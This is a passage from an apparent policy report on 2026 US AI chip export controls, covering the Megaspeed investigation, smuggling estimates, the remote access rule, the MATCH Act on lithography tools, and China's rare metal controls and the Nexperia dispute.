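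The drawback is that millions of foreign customers use cloud services for ordinary work. BIS would have to set a threshold that covered large AI projects and exempted everyone else, as it has tried to do with the 12 million limit. Too low a threshold would make foreign customers wary of American cloud companies.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, began in 2023 as a spin-off from the Chinese game company 7Road. Under the headquarters test, a company based in Singapore could buy Nvidia's chips without a licence if it had no Chinese parent. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026) describes a further allegation that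 banned chips reached a Chinese data centre linked to her. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and does not announce charges against Megaspeed.

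The departments issued the statement to rebut press reports about the case. According to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, the New York Times and Bloomberg had reported that Commerce's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. The departments deny that anyone held up the investigation. Their statement does not settle what happened that August, because it gives no date for the transfer to the Justice Department and does not mention the alleged contact.

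Members of Trump's cabinet also disagreed in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not. Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. He also said he had no plans to replace Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

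The remote access rule was also part of this dispute. In its press release announcing the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS normally writes its own regulations, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first exception they had seen.

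The timing suggests that the scandal hastened the rule. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his personal ties to Alice Huang, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the revelations had cast doubt on his argument for selling chips to China. But Commerce had been promising a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, and Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. He has announced technology restrictions before such meetings.

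A week later BIS listed Megaspeed, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

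### Prosecutions and estimates of smuggling

Renting was legal, but some companies also obtained chips by smuggling. According to the joint statement, prosecutors in six investigations since Trump returned to office have accused 17 defendants of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case in Texas involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which one company and its owner had pleaded guilty. In March 2026 it charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, but not the company itself, over servers worth about $2.5 billion.

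Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. But Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

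SemiAnalysis has since published a much larger figure. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to SemiAnalysis data, restricted Nvidia chips that need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. That would be about as many as the Commerce Department licensed for China in the six months to May 2026, and many times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

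These estimates cover different periods and use different evidence, such as sellers' advertisements, customs data and interviews with traders. They can miss many chips because smugglers hide their sales, but they can also count the same chip twice when several traders offer it. Huang's statement is the hardest to accept now, because defendants have admitted smuggling in court.

High prices suggest that smuggling has not met demand. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips has risen to $2.8 million, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Controls can make computing power much more expensive for Chinese developers even if they fail to stop smuggling.

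### What a data centre can know about its customers

BIS has few people to enforce the new rule. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security found that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS has received more money since, but it must now also review licences for five more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists enforcement capacity as one of the main open questions.

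The rule therefore relies heavily on data centre operators. An operator knows who signed the contract, who pays and how many chips the customer uses. Finding the customer's ultimate parent is easy if the customer is Alibaba, but much harder if it is a new private company whose registered owners may be acting for somebody else. Customers can also resell their computing power, and because the rule covers indirect access, the operator has to ask about the buyers too.

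The exemption for recommender systems also requires the operator to know what the chips are doing. Power use and network traffic can show that a customer is training a large model, but not easily whether it is a language model or a recommender system, and the customer has commercial reasons not to let the operator inspect the work. ByteDance could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and later use some of them for a language model, and the operator would probably have to rely on a written promise that it won't.

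However, large data centres are hard to hide, and their operators depend on a steady supply of new chips. This gives BIS strong leverage over them, even with few inspectors. Nvidia also has reason to be careful. Days before the rule came out, Downing reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to rent at least 51% of their capacity to customers from outside China. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia has since warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

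Operators seem to be taking the rule seriously so far. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in the first two weeks. Some of it may return once BIS starts granting licences. Koren expects the rule to affect China much more than listing any single company would. Enforcement will probably work best against well-known companies with large contracts, and worst against small operators willing to risk losing their supply.

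### Location checks on the chips themselves

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to detect smuggling. It would require controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be.

One method uses the time a message takes. A server in a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, then measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

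maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. If the response takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 6,000 kilometres, and the chip could be in Malaysia on a slow network or in Shanghai. A slow response is therefore only a reason to investigate further. The method also needs enough servers in the right places, and it cannot locate a chip that its owner has disconnected from the internet.

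Nvidia objects to building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that backdoors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. This argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers track their chips. A mandatory check would still give attackers one more piece of software to target, and foreign buyers might suspect that it did more than Washington admitted.

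China has already acted on that suspicion. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Beijing also had an interest in steering buyers towards Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only reason. Supporters of the Act can answer that smuggled chips have no legitimate buyers to offend, but honest customers elsewhere would have to accept the same check.

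Location checks would not have stopped the rentals, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is. They would help BIS most with chips that are moved out of their data centre, because a single officer cannot visit often enough to notice that they are gone.

### How the affected countries have responded

The southern Malaysian state of Johor, across the water from Singapore, has become one of Asia's main data centre regions, partly because of Chinese demand. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the US measures would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres in Southeast Asia, iNews24 reports. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, with effects in Thailand and Indonesia too.

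The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export American AI chips. On 12 November 2026, before the US rule came out, it said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. After BIS listed Megaspeed, officials advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

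In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own criminal law, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. A few months later its police joined the inspection of Megaspeed.

Malaysia and Singapore have strong reasons to cooperate, because under the US rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter licensing. But their cooperation in 2025 has not so far kept them off the list of five, and their data centre companies now need licences that their American competitors do not. Governments and companies can send BIS their objections until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing data centres.

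## The MATCH Act and the dispute with allies over older lithography machines

Chinese companies that cannot buy or rent enough foreign AI chips can order Chinese ones. The factories that make them have no EUV machines, so they print even the finest layers with immersion DUV machines, most of which come from ASML. The Netherlands and Japan have required licences to export the better immersion machines since 2023, but China still buys other models, and ASML still services many of the machines it has sold there. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before the US Congress, aims to stop both the sales and the servicing. The Dutch government and the European Union object that it would override their decisions about exports.

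### Printing a fine layer in several passes

An immersion machine can print lines about 43 nm wide with gaps of the same width in one exposure, so the centres of the lines are 86 nm apart. To print lines closer together, a factory uses multiple patterning, which builds up one layer of the chip in several passes.

In double patterning, the factory splits the pattern between two masks. It prints every second line, narrows the lines to about 21.5 nm and etches them. Then it coats the wafer with fresh film and prints the other lines in the gaps, so that the centres of neighbouring lines are 43 nm apart. With four masks (quadruple patterning), that distance falls to 21.5 nm and the lines are less than 11 nm wide, slightly finer than the 12 nm that a standard EUV machine prints in one exposure.

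Each new set of lines has to land exactly between the earlier ones. Engineers call the alignment error "overlay". With double patterning, an error of 1.5 nm turns two neighbouring gaps of 21.5 nm into one of 20 nm and one of 23 nm, which the chip may tolerate. With quadruple patterning, the gaps are only about 10.75 nm, so an error of 2.4 nm changes them by 22%. Export rules therefore classify immersion machines by overlay.

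Another method avoids much of the alignment problem. The factory prints a set of temporary lines and coats them with a thin film. It etches the film off the tops and removes the temporary lines, which leaves two thin walls of film in place of each line. Repeating the process on the walls gives four lines for each original one. But the method makes only regular rows, so the factory needs further exposures to remove the parts of lines that the circuit does not need. The method also needs excellent deposition and etching machines, which are mostly American and Japanese.

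The extra passes take time and cause defects. A machine that exposes 280 wafers an hour finishes only 70 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures. Suppose a chip has ten such layers and each pass has a 99.5% chance of causing no fatal defect. About 95% of chips would avoid a fatal defect with one pass per layer (0.995¹⁰), and about 82% would with four (0.995⁴⁰). TSMC accepted these drawbacks for its first 7 nm chips in 2018 and began using EUV the following year. SMIC, which cannot buy EUV machines, has had to keep using multiple patterning.

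### What the Netherlands and Japan came to license

The US controls of October 2022 stopped American companies from equipping China's advanced fabs, but ASML and the Japanese toolmakers could still do so. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding to restrict more of this equipment. They never published the terms, and each country wrote its own rules.

| In force from | Government | Licence needed for |
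|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better |
| November 2023 | United States | ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm, if they are going to an advanced Chinese fab |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two models |

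The MATCH Act has a small precedent. The United States claimed authority over two models of Dutch lithography machine because they contained American parts. Ten months later the Netherlands began requiring its own licence to export them, which returned the decision to the Dutch government. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls.

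China bought heavily while it could, and its share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. The Dutch government already required a licence for some of the models shipped in 2023, but it let ASML fill many existing orders until the end of that year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 DUV machines are now running in Chinese fabs.

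### What the bill would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers all immersion DUV machines, whatever their overlay. It also covers the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM stacks, the tools that etch flash memory at very low temperatures, and any other equipment that China cannot produce in large numbers at the standard of the market leader. No Chinese-owned fab could receive these machines or have them serviced. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.

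The bill would set stricter terms for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and China's own toolmakers. Their plants could not receive any equipment or parts subject to US law, even for making older chips. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, the bill names whole companies because a company could otherwise buy a machine for an older plant and move it to an advanced one.

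The US government would have to start negotiating with the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries as soon as the MATCH Act became law. Those countries would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. The Commerce and State Departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". After that, the departments would have to impose US controls on the machines, on American components inside them, or both.

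The bill would reach much further than US law did in 2018, when the 25% threshold for American parts apparently kept officials from blocking ASML's EUV sale. Any amount of American parts would be enough to bring a machine under US control, as would a single chip presumed to come from a factory that uses American technology. Control over components would be easier to enforce, because the light sources in many of ASML's DUV machines come from its American subsidiary Cymer, which the United States could forbid to supply any machine bound for China.

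In June Baumgartner offered a softer version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Applications to export | Refused | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at the listed plants | Refused | Licence needed |
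| Companies covered as a whole | SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US rules already restrict them, and Chinese toolmakers |

The June version would still cover Huawei and Hua Hong plants if they made advanced chips. Both versions would expire after five years and would let the United States lift its controls on an ally's exports once that ally had adopted matching ones. The United States would have to reimpose its controls if the ally later weakened its own.

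### Why parts and service may matter more than new machines

An immersion machine needs constant maintenance. Its laser chamber wears out with heavy use, its lenses warm up and distort the image slightly, and its software corrects for thousands of small errors. A loss of accuracy affects factories that rely on multiple patterning sooner than others because their alignment must be more exact. The bill defines servicing broadly enough to include repairs, calibration, software updates, remote diagnosis and training.

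A ban on servicing could shrink China's fleet, while a ban on new machines would only stop it from growing. At roughly $80 million each, $13 billion buys about 160 immersion machines, or around 75 a year. If 300 machines work 90% of the time with service and 60% without it, China would lose as much output as 100 well-maintained machines produce (300 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9), more than the 75 or so it has been adding each year. The 60% is a guess, and the real figure would probably start higher and fall as spare parts ran out. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* also treats the limit on servicing as the critical part of the bill.

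China has lost such support before. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC. The company delayed its expansion but kept making flash memory, and used more Chinese equipment. The loss of support under the bill would be harder to manage, because Chinese companies could replace some American etching and deposition tools but have no good substitute for ASML's scanners.

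Chinese factories could take parts from some machines to repair others, train their own technicians and buy spares through intermediaries. They have also had months of warning in which to stockpile. The IO+ article on ASML's position between the two powers cites critics who think a maintenance freeze would lead Chinese engineers to dismantle, modify and copy their scanners. ASML's engineers also see how customers use the machines, so if they leave, ASML and the governments that license it will know less about what Chinese factories can do.

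### The case for the bill

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, leads the Senate version with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The Office of Sen. Ricketts (2026) presents the bill as a way to hold American and allied companies to the same rules. When US controls cost American toolmakers business in China, foreign competitors can take that business if their own governments have no matching controls, and China still gets the equipment.

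The Washington advocacy group FDD Action, which supports the bill, considers DUV lithography the easiest place to control the supply chain for Chinese AI, according to IO+. DUV lithography meets the four tests for a chokepoint reasonably well. Only ASML and Nikon sell immersion machines in quantity, Chinese fabs have no equal substitute, and a newcomer would need years to catch up. The difficulty is legal authority, which belongs mainly to the Dutch and Japanese governments, and the bill is an attempt to acquire it for the United States.

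The sponsors also want to limit their own government. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the bill would make into law controls that the Commerce Department can now change by itself. After the reversals over the H20 and H200, lawmakers have reason to worry that a president might trade away equipment controls too. But those reversals also weaken the American position with allies. Critics in the Netherlands ask why ASML should give up its Chinese customers when Nvidia got permission to sell the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The sponsors can reply that many of them opposed that decision, but Dutch ministers have to deal with the United States as a whole.

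### Objections in Europe and Japan

The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position there, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on Politico. Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains.

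Šefčovič also said that European controls work and that there is no leakage. But the bill's sponsors mostly object to legal sales. China bought most of its DUV machines under rules that the Dutch government considered strict enough and the US government did not, so better enforcement in Europe would not settle the disagreement.

The Dutch object mainly to the United States deciding what ASML can sell. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made a similar point in Beijing that week. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Members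 of parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the United States risked undermining the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

Sjoerdsma said the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass, but he announced no countermeasures. Two EU legal tools might apply. The blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with a listed foreign law, and the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs and other penalties against a country that uses trade pressure to change European policy.

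Neither would protect ASML well. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU used the blocking statute, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they cared more about the American market than the Iranian one. ASML depends on American parts as well as American customers. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold EUV machines from American fabs, but that would also hurt ASML and invite retaliation. The Dutch government may therefore get more from bargaining over the terms, for example by tightening its own rules on servicing advanced fabs in exchange for keeping older ones open to ASML.

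In Japan the bill could affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. Nikon is ASML's only real competitor in immersion machines, though a much smaller one. Tokyo Electron has more to lose, since about 40% of its revenue came from China in the year to March 2025. The Japanese government aligned its controls with the American ones in 2023, but it also has to consider that China might retaliate. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened economic reprisals if Japan restricted equipment further. In September 2026 Japan protested against Chinese controls on its exports of a chipmaking chemical, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

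### China's response and ASML's rivals

Beijing objects to what it calls "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law against transactions between other countries. IO+ reports that under decrees China adopted in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could then face American penalties if it serviced a Chinese customer's machine and Chinese penalties if it refused. China could also restrict exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

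ASML has long argued that restrictions will encourage China to build its own machines. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2023 that China would do so if it could not buy them, although it would take time. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, answers that China will build its own machines in any case, and will use ASML's to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market.

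Both arguments have some merit. China was trying to make its own lithography machines long before 2023, so continued sales would not end the effort. But a Chinese fab that can get an ASML scanner has little reason to risk production on an inferior domestic one. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers customers who have no alternative, and a chance to learn from faults that appear in production. This benefit to toolmakers should be larger for immersion machines than for EUV, because the technology is easier and engineers in China have hundreds of working examples to study. The bill's sponsors tried to limit it by also denying them foreign components such as optics and lasers. In the next few years China would probably lose more from failing machines than it gained from domestic ones, but the balance over a decade or more is much less certain.

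### The revenue at stake

ASML expects China to provide around 20% of its sales in 2026, or about €8.6 billion to €9 billion of a forecast €43 billion to €45 billion. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, including $1 billion to $1.5 billion from service.

The full amount is an upper limit, because foreign-owned fabs in China could keep buying and, while the AI boom lasts, other chipmakers might buy some of the machines that Chinese customers could not. The service income would be harder to replace because it comes from machines already installed in China.

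### The bill's place in the 2027 defence bill

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The House approved its version for fiscal year 2027 in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on a common text.

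Early on 8 December, the MATCH Act seemed at risk of being left out. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the proposal was too broad and needed amending, which could delay it until 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the act.

According to Techkoll, the text the negotiators released late on 8 December includes the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include all three. Techkoll cites the South China Morning Post, which describes the text as pressing allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese chip plants. That description would fit either the April bill or the June amendment, so it leaves unclear whether ASML would face a refusal or a licence requirement, a large difference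 for the company.

The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. If the president signs the bill and the June deadlines apply, the Netherlands and Japan will have until about August 2027 to adopt matching controls, or until October with the extension.

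## China's controls on rare metals, and the Nexperia dispute

If the MATCH Act passes, China could respond by restricting raw materials, as it has done after several earlier US controls. Chip factories and their equipment suppliers need gallium, germanium and rare earths, and China refines most of the world's supply of each. Since 2023 it has introduced export licences for these metals and banned some sales to the United States, though it later suspended the ban under a trade truce that now runs into January 2027. In October 2025 it also blocked exports of very cheap chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, and car factories as far away as Mexico ran short of parts.

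### Where the metals go

An AI processor is almost entirely silicon, but factories need germanium to make the newest ones. To make a 2 nm transistor, they grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon. Gallium compounds handle high frequencies and high power better than silicon, and they can emit light. Manufacturers use them in radio chips for phones and radar, in power supplies, and in some of the lasers that send data through a data centre's optical cables.

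Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry, and they matter more in chipmaking machines than in chips. Neodymium magnets drive the stage that moves the wafer in a lithography machine. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep these magnets strong when they get hot. Yttrium oxide lines etching machines because the plasma would wear away most other materials and scatter particles onto the wafer.

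| Material | China's share in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Gallium, newly produced | About 99% |
| Germanium, refined | About 60% |
| Rare earths, mined | About 69% |
| Rare earths, refining capacity | 91% |

The gallium and mining shares come from the US Geological Survey, and the germanium share is a common industry estimate. The refining figure is from S&P Global, as cited in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

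None of these metals is especially scarce in the ground. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Bauxite contains tiny amounts of gallium, which build up in the liquid that refineries use to dissolve the ore. Plants in Germany and Kazakhstan produced gallium too, but stopped in the 2010s after Chinese refineries had driven the price down. Germanium comes mainly from zinc refining and coal ash.

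Rare earths are hard to refine because they occur together and behave almost identically. A refiner mixes the dissolved metals with an oily liquid that absorbs one slightly more readily than another, then repeats the step. If each step multiplies the ratio between two metals by 1.5, an equal mixture takes about 17 steps to reach 99.9% purity (1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985). A plant that separates the whole group needs hundreds of steps. The United States mined about 12% of the world's rare earths in 2024, but its only large mine sent much of its output to China for separation until April 2025.

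### From licences to a rule on foreign goods

China announced most of its controls within days of an American or Dutch measure.

| Announced | China's control | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, from August | The Netherlands published its licence rule for DUV machines |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | BIS announced its control on HBM |
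| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them | Trump announced tariffs on most countries |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made goods | BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries |

The licensing requirement for rare earth exports, introduced in April 2025, did the most damage. Officials were slow to issue licences, and in May China's magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. Foreign buyers complained that officials asked for photographs of their products and details of their customers, so the licences also gave Beijing information about foreign supply chains.

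The October rules came closest to the US foreign direct product rule, because they required a Chinese licence for certain goods that foreign companies made and sold outside China. One part followed that rule's model and covered rare earth materials and magnets made abroad with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology. Another part covered listed products, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A foreign magnet worth $10,000 would have needed a licence if it contained $10 of Chinese rare earths. The usual American threshold for goods bound for China is 25%.

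Chinese officials would have separately reviewed each application involving chips of 14 nm and below, advanced memory, or the machines that make them. This would have given Beijing a say over the suppliers of ASML and TSMC.

China's rule would have been harder to enforce than the American one. BIS can enforce its rule through a few foundries, but metals pass through many more companies. A Japanese company might melt Chinese and Australian dysprosium into one alloy and never learn whose machine the finished magnet went into. Beijing would have relied mainly on threatening to stop supplying anyone who broke the rule, which would have worried most buyers because they need regular deliveries. China suspended the content rule before it was due to start on 1 December 2025.

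### The truce and its two deadlines in January

BIS published the Affiliates Rule, the US measure that preceded the October rules, on 30 September 2025. It extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. It would stop a listed company from buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not yet named.

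Trump answered the Chinese rules by threatening an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China agreed to suspend the October rules and the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and lowered its tariffs. According to a White House summary reported by Fortune (2025), China also promised to end its investigations of American chip companies and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and germanium, so that an exporter could supply a customer without applying again for each shipment.

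The White House said at the time that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals, but the licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in place. BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reports that exports of yttrium and scandium were still the most tightly restricted in May 2026. After Trump visited Beijing that month, the White House promised only that China would "address" American concerns about shortages. Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* interprets this as a tacit admission that the licensing system will last. China's statements after the visit did not mention a rare earth deal, according to S&P Global (2026).

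Most of the suspensions were due to end on 9 or 10 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a two-month extension in September, before a visit by Xi to Washington, and said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China confirmed the extension of its suspensions on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its own suspension the same day in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On 24 November, China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium, which had a separate deadline, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

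| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users (2024) | In force |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's rules of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
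| US Affiliates Rule (2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, between these announcements. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. EconoTimes reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expected the two sides to negotiate up to the January deadline. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

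Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS released its rule on remote access to AI chips. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" but extended its suspension of the metals ban the following week. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese trade institute called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". China may also have preferred to save the ban for the January negotiations, by which time the MATCH Act could be law.

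### How a dispute over cheap chips stopped car factories

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that switch currents and protect circuits. It sells more than 100 billion of them a year, many for a few cents each. The company was once part of Philips, and the Chinese electronics company Wingtech took control of it in 2019. Before the dispute, Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and sent about 70% of its chips to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

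BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia was a separate company, so the listing did not cover it, but the Affiliates Rule would have. According to Dutch court documents, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption.

On 30 September 2025, the day BIS published the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods that let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia for a year. He said he had acted because of serious mismanagement and the risk that Europe would lose important technology, and he denied that Washington had asked him to. At the same time, Nexperia's other executives went to court, accusing Zhang of making the company order $200 million of wafers from a Shanghai factory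 he owned, when it needed $80 million at most. The court in Amsterdam suspended him and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. Wingtech denied wrongdoing.

On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese plant and its subcontractors from exporting. Carmakers had only a few weeks' supply of its chips. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico on 28 October, cut production in the United States and Canada, and later estimated that the shortage would cost it about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion) in profit. Nexperia's Dutch management made the shortage worse by halting wafer deliveries to the Dongguan plant, which it said had stopped paying and no longer followed instructions.

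China began to allow exports for civilian use again in early November, after the Busan meeting, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But the court's measures remained in force, and wafer shipments did not resume. Honda had to stop production at plants in Japan and China around the New Year because it was still short of chips. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation of how Nexperia had been run.

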